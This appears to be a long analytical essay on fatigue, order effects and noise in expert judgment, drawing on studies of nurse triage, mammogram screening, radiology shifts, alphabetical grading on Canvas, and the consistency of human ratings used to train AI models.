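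The Scottish and Swedish studies disagree about breaks. The Scottish effect was about d = 0.22, while the upper limit of the Swedish interval is 0.02. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the Scottish one compares the first call after a break with the last call before the next, while the Swedish one averages five calls on each side of a break. Suppose that nurses take seven calls between breaks. The first five are calls 1 to 5 and the last five are calls 3 to 7, so the two groups are only two calls apart on average. At the Scottish estimate of 5.5% per call, the Swedish study should have found a d of about 0.06. At 2.2% per call, the bottom of the Scottish interval, it should have found about 0.02. A small effect of breaks is therefore roughly compatible with both studies, but 5.5% per call is probably too high for the Swedish nurses.

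Differences in measurement may also have contributed. Andersson and colleagues inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so nurses may have spent some of these gaps on paperwork, which would hide a real benefit of rest. They had planned to count gaps of up to an hour, but shortened the limit to 40 minutes after Allan and a colleague pointed out that the longest standard break was 30. The studies also measured different outcomes. If fatigue only made nurses more likely to have a caller seen the same day, the Scottish measure would register every such change in full, while the Swedish average would be diluted by all the calls where nothing changed.

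Software is a less likely explanation, because nurses on the comparable British service also use a program that guides them through symptoms. Allan suggested that such a program could reduce the effort of deciding and the room for variation.

The Scottish trend could also reflect changes in who was calling. Nurses in Sweden gave the highest rating more often later in their afternoon and night shifts, which the researchers attribute largely to the time of day. But if callers in Scotland had simply become sicker as the day went on, referrals should have risen with time on shift as well as with time since a break, and they did not rise significantly with time on shift.

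### Eighty-two studies of health professionals

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies, 72 of them quantitative, in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*. Researchers had found a significant effect in 45% of their tests for decision fatigue. The reviewers, who include Allan, also found that the studies defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly. They proposed redefining it as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones accumulates.

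The 45% is far more than chance would produce, since only about one test in 20 should be significant if there were no effect and no other problem. The share of settings where fatigue is real could still be higher than 45%, because small studies can miss true effects, or lower, because journals may be less willing to publish null results. Counting significant results also gives an hourly trend in prescriptions the same weight as a comparison of nurses who take calls from the same pool of callers.

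The Swedish nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8am and 19.3% at around 6pm, an odds ratio of about 1.4. That is a bigger change than the rise in antibiotic prescriptions in Linder's famous study, and it is in the direction that decision fatigue predicts. But when tired and fresh nurses took calls in the same half-hour, they gave the highest rating at nearly the same rate. Andersson and colleagues think the trend probably reflects who calls in the evening, when ordinary clinics are closed.

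Allan accepts that the mix of calls may explain the Swedish trend but doubts that this explanation applies everywhere. In a review of the finished paper, Allan pointed to decisions that hardly vary from case to case, such as whether to wash hands on entering a ward, where compliance also falls during a shift. Allan also gives the example of reading medical scans.

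## Mammogram readers in long sessions

Breast screening lets researchers check expert judgments against the truth. Experts look for cancer in mammograms (X-rays of the breast) from women without symptoms. Biopsies show which of the women they call back have the disease, and many of the cancers they miss come to light within a few years. Fewer than one in 100 of the women screened has cancer, and an expert may read hundreds of cases in a sitting. Psychologists would expect a vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare targets the longer they spend on a task.

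### Wartime radar and Mackworth's clock

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) trace the idea that vigilance declines during long watches to the Second World War. Radar operators in Britain's Royal Air Force detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch and fewer aircraft after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had RAF observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report the rare times it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended 30-minute shifts. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that a phone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

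Psychologists still disagree about whether the observers' discrimination declines or their decision threshold rises. In the early 1960s Donald Broadbent argued that the threshold rises, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of discrimination. A 1995 review of 42 studies found such a loss under most conditions. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms to distinguish between the two explanations. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes the same problem.

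Suppose an observer catches 84% of targets and wrongly reports 0.13% of non-targets. If the threshold rises by half a standard deviation, hits fall to 69% and false alarms to 0.02%. In a test with 200 non-targets, the observer will probably make no false alarms at either threshold. The experimenter sees only the fall in hits and may mistake it for a loss of discrimination.

Broadbent also concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the target stays in view. Unlike a radar blip, which vanishes, a mammogram stays on the screen until the expert decides.

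### The CO-OPS trial

In England, two experts examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third expert or a group usually decides. Both experts normally read each batch of mammograms in the same order, so if both become less vigilant as they go, the women at the end get two weak readings. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes a planned trial of a simple remedy, in which the second expert reads the batch in reverse order.

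They had some reason to think position mattered. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had used records from seven readers at one centre and found a recall rate 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reported results for 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches of mammograms to one of four arrangements: both readers going forwards through the batch, both going backwards, only the first going backwards, or only the second going backwards. A reader going backwards therefore could not tell whether the other was doing the same.

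| Outcome | Opposite order | Same order | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Woman recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

The remedy did not work. The team had hoped to find one extra cancer per 2,000 women (0.05 percentage points), which is just outside the interval. In 30 of the centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres where the second reader could not.

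However, the trial was a weak test of whether individual readers become less vigilant. Suppose that every reader misses 10% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 20% in the second, and that the two readers' misses are unrelated. If they read in the same order, 1% of cancers in the first half and 4% in the second are missed by both readers, or 2.5% overall. If they read in opposite orders, 2% are missed by both throughout. Reversing the order would therefore catch one more cancer in every 200, or about one for every 23,000 women screened, which is far too few for the trial to detect.

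The records of individual readers are more informative. The odds that a reader detected a cancer were almost the same for the 40th case in a batch as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). A decline as steep as the one in the example is therefore unlikely. Readers also recalled fewer women as a batch went on, although the team had not set out to test this.

### Fewer recalls as a session goes on

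A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, but experts often read several in a row. For their 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues joined consecutive batches into sessions, counting 20 minutes without a decision as a break. They analysed data from 1,069,566 women and all 360 experts.

The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Cancer detection did not change significantly.

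The parole boards also said yes less often as a session went on, and critics asked whether the early cases were stronger. Differences between early and late patients can't explain the pattern in the mammogram trial, because software chose at random whether a batch was read from the top or the bottom of the list. Recall fell and reading sped up in both directions. If the women at the top had more suspicious images, recall would have risen for readers who started at the bottom. The published comparison covers only the first 60 places in a batch, but about half of the decline happens there.

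Selective dropout could also have caused the decline, because readers chose when to stop. If fast readers who recall few women also work the longest sessions, they supply most of the late cases. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only sessions that reached a given length, and the decline remained. They also found that readers had not distorted the results by moving cases within a batch.

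Breaks partly reversed the change. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. Rules that require frequent breaks, such as the NHS guidance that set one every 10 to 15 minutes for cervical screening, would probably lead to more false alarms in mammography.

Which reader examines a mammogram affects the recall decision for more women than the mammogram's place in the queue does. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, used the trial's data on 401,682 women whose second reader did not know the first reader's decision. The two readers disagreed on whether to recall 6.4% of women at their first screening and 2.8% at later ones. At least one reader wanted to recall 26,929 of the women, but both readers wanted to recall only 47% of that group.

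### A stricter threshold

By the 200th case, readers recalled women 30% less often and spent a quarter less time on each one. Their ability to distinguish women with cancer from those without it, measured by d′, did not fall, but their threshold for recall rose. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could establish this only because the screening service had biopsy results and a record of cancers that doctors diagnosed over the next three years. With recall records alone, the pattern would have looked like decision fatigue, as if tired readers were falling back on "normal".

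The researchers explain the change with a model that Wolfe and colleagues developed for searches with rare targets. The model has two thresholds, one for how suspicious a spot must look before the searcher reports it and one for when to stop searching. When targets are rare, people stop sooner and demand more evidence, and a long run of normal mammograms may have the same effect. The researchers suggest that readers found as many cancers as before because they start out very cautious, recalling women with only minimal signs, so a slightly stricter threshold mainly spares healthy women from recall.

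A stricter threshold would normally make readers miss more cancers. False alarms fell from 4.7% of healthy women in the first 30 cases of the working day to 3.5% in cases 91 to 200. In the standard signal detection model, if a stricter threshold alone caused that drop, a reader who had been catching 80% of cancers would then catch about 76%.

The English data can't rule out a loss of this size. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five further cases read (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds of detection (interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise). The uncertainty is large because screening a million women detected only 8,761 cancers.

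Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases in a row if they wish. If the best estimates are right, 10,000 readings done 200th in a session rather than first would produce about 140 fewer recalls and about six fewer detected cancers, though the second reader would catch some of the missed cancers. The reduction in recalls may justify this, but the study does not show that long sessions leave cancer detection unharmed.

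### The Norwegian data

A study from Norway did find a small loss. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings of mammograms from 610,104 women by 148 radiologists. The first four columns below give their adjusted estimates, and the last applies the formula for d′ to them:

| Place in batch | Cancers flagged per 1,000 readings | False alarms (% of readings) | Sensitivity | d′ |
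|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 4.0 | 5.4 | 88.6% | 2.83 |
| 100th | 3.8 | 4.6 | 86.9% | 2.82 |
| 200th | 3.6 | 3.9 | 84.8% | 2.80 |
| 300th | 3.4 | 3.3 | 82.4% | 2.78 |

Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that the radiologist flagged, fell by about 6 percentage points over 290 cases, but d′ barely changed. The Norwegian radiologists therefore seem to have become stricter about flagging cases too, with little loss of discrimination, and in their case the stricter threshold visibly reduced the share of cancers they caught. The fall in flagged cancers between the 10th and 200th cases is about 10%, close to the best estimate for England, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

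The Norwegian figures also have a weakness. Radiologists were supposed to read the images in the order the women had attended, but they sometimes heard about suspicious cases and read those first. They flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three places, compared with 3.8 after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues left the first three places out of their adjusted estimates, but if the practice continued beyond those places, fewer cancers remained to be found later.

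They also counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it. By this count, misses rose from 0.60 per 1,000 readings at the 10th place to 0.69 at the 200th, but the change was not significant. Adding hits and misses gives 4.6 known cancers per 1,000 at the 10th place and 4.3 at the 200th. Either late cases included fewer cancers or both radiologists missed more of them. The data can't show which, because they leave out cancers that appeared between screenings. The English study included those cancers.

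Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70, far fewer than the 200 the English team would allow. Neither group compared session lengths in a randomised trial, and the right limit also depends on how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer.

### Errors late in a shift

Performance in a session of an hour or two is a poor guide to performance in the tenth hour of a shift. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) describes a study in which ten radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) read 8,062 scans on shifts of more than ten hours. In the last two hours, 2% of the residents' preliminary reports had major discrepancies with the final reports, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018), a study of 2.9 million examinations, found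 more major discrepancies on longer and busier shifts, and in the later part of a shift.

*Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a 2025 review, cites research in which radiologists' errors came 8.97 hours into a shift on average and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. The average is hard to interpret without knowing how many scans radiologists read in each hour. The review also reports that rates of major discrepancies for X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans hardly differed between day shifts (0.13%) and overnight shifts (0.14%).

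Workload and rest may matter more than the time of day. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) describes a hospital that limited shifts to 12 hours and required 24 hours of rest before a night shift. Its junior radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day. Their night reports needed slightly fewer corrections, but the difference was not significant.

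The best evidence that a long day reduces accuracy comes from laboratory tests in which the researchers knew the right answers. Krupinski and colleagues had 40 radiologists and residents look for fractures in 60 cases before and after a day's work. Accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scale measures how well readers distinguish cases with fractures from cases without, so a change in how readily they report a fracture would not alone explain the fall. In a similar test with chest scans, residents got worse but experienced radiologists did not. Hanna's team tested 12 radiologists and residents, who scored 0.926 during the day and 0.806 after a night shift. Such tests contain far more abnormal scans than ordinary practice, and nobody's health depends on the answers, so the size of the effect may be different in hospitals.

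The hospital studies have realistic conditions but a less certain standard of truth, because a discrepancy usually means that another radiologist disagreed. For example, *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026) counts any difference a consultant identifies when reviewing the resident's report the next day. The total can include both missed findings and false alarms, so a rise could come from a changed threshold as well as from poorer discrimination. Patients scanned at the end of a night may also be harder to diagnose, and a hospital can't control for this by reversing the order in which emergencies arrive.

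## University graders working through a class in alphabetical order

In the English mammogram trial, software chose at random which end of a batch each reader started from. University grading software usually lists students in the same order every time. Canvas, the most widely used learning management system in US and Canadian colleges, sorts students' work by surname by default, so a grader who follows the list always reads Adams's essay first and Zimmerman's last.

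In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* (2023), Pei, Wang and Li looked for effects of alphabetical grading order at the University of Michigan. Human graders there had marked 30 million pieces of work by 144,405 students between 2014 and 2022. The team removed pass/fail assignments, attendance marks and assignments graded in under five seconds per student, which left about 10 million marks.

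*Management Science* accepted the paper in May 2026. Pei's publication list, *Recent Preprints*, gives it a new title that refers to 70 million records instead of 30 million. The estimates that news reports and universities have quoted come from the 2023 and 2024 drafts.

### Lower marks later in the queue

Pei and colleagues put all the marks on one scale by subtracting the assignment's average and dividing by its standard deviation (SD). They then compared papers at different places in a grader's queue, controlling for the grader, the size of the class and the student's grades, sex, ethnicity, nationality and course load. The table shows how far marks fell below those of the first ten papers, in SDs:

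| Place in queue | All orders | Near-random order | Z to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.33 |

The drop for the last group is about 3.5 points out of 100, according to ScienceAlert's *Your Initials Could Seriously Impact the Grade You Receive for an Assignment*, which reports on the 2024 draft.

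In the last two columns, marks fell along the queue both when graders ignored the alphabet and when they worked backwards through it, and by more than in the full sample. This helps to separate the effect of a paper's position from that of the student's ability. If students with late surnames were simply weaker, marks should not have fallen when graders ignored the alphabet, and should have risen when they worked backwards.

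The researchers called an assignment's grading queue near-random if the correlation between surname and position was between −0.2 and 0.2, but nobody had shuffled the papers. Some of these graders may have marked papers in order of submission, leaving late papers, which tend to be weaker, until the end. When the researchers removed the last 10% of papers submitted, the drop for places 51–60 shrank from 0.21 to 0.18 SD. Graders may also set aside confusing or incomplete papers and return to them later. Some of the decline could therefore come from the papers rather than the graders.

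### The gap between early and late surnames

Surname is a better guide here than position in the grading order, because students can't change their surname by handing in late. The team compared assignments graded alphabetically with those graded in near-random order. Alphabetical grading raised marks by 0.016 SD for students whose surnames start with A to E and lowered them by 0.017 SD for those whose surnames start with U to Z.

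The text of the 2023 draft describes these effects as about 0.15 SD, ten times the figures in its own results table. The table is almost certainly right. *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2024) puts the effect at 0.3 points up for early surnames and 0.3 points down for late ones, a gap of 0.6 points in 100. If 0.21 SD is about 3.5 points, one SD is about 17 points, so 0.3 points is a little under 0.02 SD, close to the table's figures.

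The surname gap is much smaller than the 3.5-point drop because most queues are short. About 66% of papers by A–E students were among the first ten a grader marked, compared with 25% of papers by U–Z students. Only 3% of the U–Z papers were in places 51–60. Multiplying the share of papers at each place by the drop in the table's first column gives an expected gap of about 0.04 SD, close to the 0.033 SD the team measured.

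The 0.6 points are also not the difference between the two groups' marks. In the 2023 data, U–Z students had the highest average of any surname group. With controls, they scored 0.046 SD above A–E students when graded in near-random order and still about 0.013 SD above them when graded in alphabetical order. Alphabetical grading therefore removed most of their lead but did not reverse it. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, says that students with late surnames got lower marks even among similar students, which does not match these figures.

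Each assignment's marks average zero on the team's scale, so if one group gains, another has to lose. The even split between 0.3 points up and 0.3 points down therefore doesn't show that graders are too generous at first and too harsh later. The same numbers would appear if only the late marks were too low, or only the early ones too high.

When graders worked from Z to A, students with late surnames gained instead, and those with early surnames lost. About 5% of graders work in this order, according to UMSI. It is hard to see how differences in ability could favour early surnames when the grader starts at A and late surnames when the grader starts at Z.

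### How late papers could create a surname gap

The way the researchers sorted assignments could produce some of this pattern even if graders never changed their standards. They ordered submissions by when the grader last entered or changed each mark, so a submission that arrives late or is regraded moves to the back. They counted an assignment as alphabetical only if the correlation between surname order and grading position was above 0.8.

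Suppose a grader marks a class of 20 in perfect alphabetical order, except for one late paper. If the late paper is Zimmerman's, it was going to be last anyway, and the correlation is still 1. If it is Adams's, it moves from first place to last, and the correlation falls to about 0.71. The assignment then no longer counts as alphabetical. For a class of *n* students with evenly spaced surnames, the new correlation is:

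1 − 6/(*n* + 1)

This is 0.8 or less in any class of up to 29, and the average class in the data had about 28 students. The alphabetical group therefore keeps late papers from the end of the alphabet but loses many from the start. Because late papers tend to get lower marks, A–E students would look better in this group and U–Z students worse. In the Z-to-A group, the same process would favour students with surnames late in the alphabet.

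The distortion could be large compared with the effect. If 4% of papers are late and score half an SD lower, removing them all from the A–E group would raise its average by 0.02 SD, more than the 0.016 SD the researchers found. The real distortion is probably smaller, since a single late paper matters less in a large class and Pei and colleagues say they controlled for the order in which students submitted their work. An experiment in which the software assigned the grading order at random would avoid the problem, because researchers could compare papers by their assigned position, even if some were graded out of order.

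### Stricter, less accurate or better at finding errors

A fall in marks could mean that graders become stricter, or that they become better at spotting mistakes. *Unintended Consequences of Order of Grading*, a post on the Georgetown University provost's blog, lists the second possibility among several that the study could not test.

Pei and colleagues argue that late grading is worse as well as stricter. They used language models to score graders' comments for tone and politeness. Comments on the 51st to 60th papers graded were 0.14 SD more negative and 0.08 SD less polite than comments on the first ten, after what the researchers say was an adjustment for the mark itself. Students whose papers were graded late also sent more questions and regrading requests. In the 2024 draft, as quoted by ScienceAlert, the researchers wrote that this "directly indicates that the grading quality is indeed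 lower".

Blunt comments and disputed marks are only indirect evidence of grading errors. A blunt comment can be accurate, and a student may dispute a correct deduction because a classmate lost no marks for the same mistake. Students also rarely complain that a mark is too high. If graders miss errors in the first ten papers and catch them in the fiftieth, the complaints will come from students graded late, even though the early marks are the wrong ones.

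The figures for complaints have a further weakness. Students requested a new mark about 3 more times per 1,000 papers for those graded 51st to 60th than for the first ten. But the spread in these requests implies an average below 1 per 1,000, so the increase is several times the average rate. Re-marking could explain some of it, because a paper moves to the back of the queue when a student complains and the grader changes the mark. In those cases, the complaint causes the late position.

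Comparing surnames gives a weaker result. Students with A–E surnames made about 3 fewer requests per 10,000 papers when grading was alphabetical than when it was near-random, and those with U–Z surnames made 1 more, a difference that could easily be chance. Re-marking can distort this comparison too, since an assignment is more likely to drop out of the alphabetical group if a student named Adams gets a new mark than if one named Zimmerman does.

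People can become more discerning as they rate a series of items. In an experiment for *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, Wang and Pananjady (2022) had 240 online workers rate five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items got lower scores when they came later, and the best item got a somewhat higher score. Workers seem to have kept their early scores close together in case something better or worse was coming. By the end, they had seen most of the items and could tell them apart more accurately.

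The same test would help interpret the Canvas records. If graders learn to find errors, weak papers should lose more marks than strong ones as the queue goes on, and late marks should agree more closely with other measures of ability. If graders get tired and careless, that agreement should weaken. Pei and colleagues could have used their 3.8 million marks from automatically graded work, mostly short quizzes, as such a measure, but their 2023 draft reports only how average marks change. Like the yes rate for mammogram readers, average marks don't separate a change in threshold from a change in discrimination.

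The pattern of the decline suggests that learning was not the only cause, unless the papers at the very end were weaker. People usually learn most from the first few examples, so an effect of learning should level off. Marks instead kept falling at a similar rate, and the drop from places 41–50 to 51–60 was the largest.

Graders might also give lower marks after giving out many high ones, to keep the class average down. This would resemble the quotas that researchers considered as an explanation for asylum judges' decisions, and it would lower the marks of papers graded later even if the grader weren't tired.

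### Other studies of marking

Earlier studies of marking do not show markers becoming steadily stricter. In *Rater Effects on Essay Scoring*, Leckie and Baird (2011) analysed the marking of England's 2008 national writing test for 14-year-olds and found no significant overall drift in severity, but individual markers' severity was unstable over time. If some markers become harsher while others become more lenient, average severity hardly changes, but a student's mark still depends on when their marker reached the essay.

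*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Attali, 2011) found that professional raters for a large standardised test scored each essay closer to the score they had just given the previous one. This is the opposite of the contrast effect that may have influenced asylum judges and umpires. It makes consecutive scores more alike but does not by itself lower them over a session.

Pei and colleagues cite two studies, by Bhargava (2008) and by Goldbach and colleagues (2022), that found no significant link between marks and grading order. They attribute this to the studies' small samples from a few kinds of class. Goldbach and colleagues also analysed only the exams after the 50th, so they could not have seen a decline over the first 50.

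In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), students graded one another's projects in sessions of 8 to 12 presentations. The researchers expected the first projects to get higher grades, but their share of top grades did not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.23). This doesn't contradict the Canvas result, because marks on Canvas fell by only about 0.05 SD from the first ten papers to the next ten, a drop too small for a study of a few short sessions to detect.

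Pei and colleagues found the decline in every subject group, from engineering to the humanities. The surname gap was clearer in the social sciences and humanities, where answers are less often simply right or wrong.

### How large the effect is

The 3.5-point drop is about a fifth of the standard deviation of marks, and it applies only to work graded at the end of a long queue. The surname gap of 0.6 points is about a thirtieth of a standard deviation.

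Inconsistency in a single grader is probably much larger than either. If graders are as consistent as the professionals in Ashton's review, whose test-retest reliability averaged .78, occasion noise adds a random error of about 8 points to each mark (17 × √(1 − .78)). Two different graders would normally disagree by more than one grader marking the same work twice, because of level noise. If marks fall steadily by 3.5 points between the first ten and last ten places in a queue of 60, the fall has an SD of about 1.2 points. The error equation uses squared values, and the square of this SD is less than a fortieth of the square of the occasion noise.

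On a single essay, random variation in grading can lower a student's mark far more than being graded late does. Over a whole degree, grading order matters relatively more, because the random variation tends to average out while the student's place in the alphabet stays the same.

### How a default order turns noise into bias

Before electronic grading, a student's place in the pile depended on who handed in first and how the grader picked up the papers. As The Hechinger Report points out, no student was likely to be at the bottom every time. The disadvantage of being read late would therefore usually even out.

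Random errors shrink when a student's marks are averaged, in proportion to the square root of the number of marks. A fixed disadvantage does not shrink. The 30 million records in the Michigan data come to about 200 for each student. Using the estimates above, and assuming that errors on different assignments are unrelated, the typical errors in a student's average would be:

| Marks in the average | Grader's inconsistency | Place in a shuffled queue | Gap between early and late surnames |
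|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 points | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 16 | 2 points | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 200 | 0.6 points | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |

Over 200 marks, the surname gap becomes as large as the error from the grader's inconsistency, although for a single mark it is less than a tenth as large. As in the hypothetical clinic, whether the result is noise or bias depends on the schedule.

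The gap doesn't grow over a course, though The Hechinger Report suggests that small deductions add up and can turn an A-minus into a B-plus. Losing 0.6 points on every assignment lowers the average by 0.6 points, so the final grade changes only for students who were already that close to a boundary. *First come better served*, an article in the student newspaper The Tulane Hullabaloo, puts the effect of alphabetical grading on cumulative grade point average at no more than 0.004. A full 0.6-point gap would produce an effect of about 0.06 if ten marks are worth one grade point. The reported effect may be smaller partly because many courses use other grading orders or rely on automatically graded tests.

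Even a small bias is worth removing when the remedy takes almost no effort. Pei told UMSI that the idea for the study came partly from data labelling for machine learning, another long and tedious task, but one in which the order is random. Shuffling the papers for each assignment would keep the same students from always being graded last, though it would not make graders more consistent. Grading from A to Z on one assignment and from Z to A on the next would balance the positions of early and late surnames even faster.

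Georgetown University's post also advises instructors to grade in smaller batches, take breaks and check afterwards whether the last marks look too low. These steps could reduce the drift itself, but the Canvas study did not test them. If marks fall because graders get better at finding errors, a break won't help, and rechecking the first papers would be more useful.

Canvas added an option to randomise the order in May 2024, after the company saw a draft of the study. The Hechinger Report found that alphabetical order was still the default and that instructors had to change it in the settings. The three other large learning management systems in the US and Canada also listed students by surname, according to Pei and colleagues.

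## Human ratings used to train AI models

Like university graders, people who rate AI responses judge one short text after another, often for an hour or more. It is harder to find out whether order and fatigue affect these raters in the same way, because most of the rating datasets that developers train on contain no repeated items. Without repeats, nobody can check how often a rater would give the same item the same rating again.

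Two public datasets allow something close to this check. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used them to argue that many ratings do not reflect real preferences. In political surveys, people often answer questions they have no opinion on. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes, and when researchers ask again months later, the answers can look almost random. Ghafouri and colleagues think that people who rate AI responses also give non-attitudes, and that developers then train models on them.

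Researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found gaps this large in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in the PRISM dataset and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in the PluriHarms dataset. One PRISM rater scored identical replies to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They report that leaving out the least consistent PluriHarms raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests and moved average ratings by about 13 points. The paper's appendices support weaker versions of these results.

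### How researchers collected the ratings

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a site where researchers find paid participants. Of these, 1,396 held conversations with AI models. The participant wrote an opening message, up to four models answered it, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display the number. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to each further message. These usually differed because the model chose its words with some randomness. Researchers still use the ratings, for example in *PRISM-X* (2026), which tests ways of fitting models to individual users.

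In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to fulfil each of 150 requests. An AI model had written the requests at 11 levels, from benign to clearly harmful. The researchers took 64% of them from the three middle levels, where they expected people to disagree most. Each person rated every request once, in a different random order.

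### Similar items with different scores

In 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, the participant's message was the same both times, but the AI's answer was the same in only 65. In the other 71, the participant had given different scores to different answers, as the task required.

The same paper gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. It does not explain the difference, but the pairs may be different answers to the same message. The opening messages of PRISM's 8,011 conversations drew about 30,000 answers, which form between 42,000 and 44,000 such pairs. If those are the pairs the paper counted, the 54.9% mostly shows that people liked one model's answer better than another's. The paper's claim that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs may have the same explanation.

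In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests, which up to 100 raters judged. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the pairs equivalent. In the other four, they thought one request was more harmful, for example because it concerned younger children. Their headline figure nevertheless counts every gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency, even if the rater gave the higher score to the request that the researchers considered worse. The appendix allows a rough breakdown:

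| Type of pair | Comparisons | Scores more than 15 points apart | Of these, in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent requests (3 pairs) | 281 | 82 | none expected |
| One request more harmful (4 pairs) | 392 | 137 | 106 |

By the researchers' own standard, then, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies were correct judgments. (The remaining 21 or so were presumably gaps of exactly 15 points. The main text defines the categories differently from the appendix, but only the appendix's version fits a total of 240.)

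The equivalent pairs are better evidence. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the scores were more than 30 points apart. Two requests about finding security flaws in an app had almost the same average score, 48.2 and 49.3, but 22.2% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. The differences ran in both directions and cancelled out, so they look like noise.

For a pair of requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, however, the average rating was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other, and one rater gave them 100 and 0. The wording may have biased the raters, but they could also reasonably have found one version more sinister, since it asks how to raise reactivity rapidly and the other asks how to maximise power output. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

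A gap of 15 points is also fairly ordinary when someone judges the same thing twice. PRISM scores have a standard deviation of 29.3. If the raters were as consistent as the professionals in Ashton's review, with a test-retest reliability of .78, the difference between two scores for the same item would have a standard deviation of about 19 points (29.3 × √(2 × .22)). About 44% of repeat scores would differ from the first by at least 15 points. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because part of the 29.3 comes from differences between raters. Still, gaps of this size don't show that raters of AI responses are less consistent than doctors or weather forecasters.

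Ghafouri and colleagues added a survey in which 15 people rated two reworded pairs of requests. They report that the average score shifted by 17.7 points per pair, with a standard deviation of 11.5, which implies a shift of about 26 points for one pair. They also report that only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed any score by 15 points or more. Two people could not have moved the average that far, even by changing their scores from one end of the scale to the other, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

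### Identical answers with different scores

The most striking examples come from 44 PRISM pairs in which one person gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same message. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, and by 35 on average. These pairs can't show how often raters contradict themselves, because the researchers selected only pairs with a gap of at least 15 points. The paper doesn't report how many pairs of identical answers got similar scores. Three of the 44 pairs also come from the "Hello" example (10 and 50, 10 and 100, 50 and 100).

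Some of the paired scores may have been given to two copies of an answer on the same screen, although Ghafouri and colleagues treat them as judgments on separate occasions. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed two answers from the same model side by side, and for a simple message these could easily be identical. One rater, for example, gave 100 and 50 to the same reply to a message of thanks. A rater who sees two copies may think the task requires choosing between them, or may score one and ignore the other. Four of the published examples include a score of 50, which could mean that the rater didn't move the slider, if sliders started in the middle. The "Hello" scores can't all have come from one screen, because no screen had more than two answers from one model. PRISM records the conversation and turn for every score, so researchers could count how many of the 44 pairs shared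 a screen.

The items may also have been less alike than they look, because the researchers matched the message, the answer and the model, but apparently not the earlier conversation. For example, the reply "You're welcome" may deserve a higher score if the advice before it was good.

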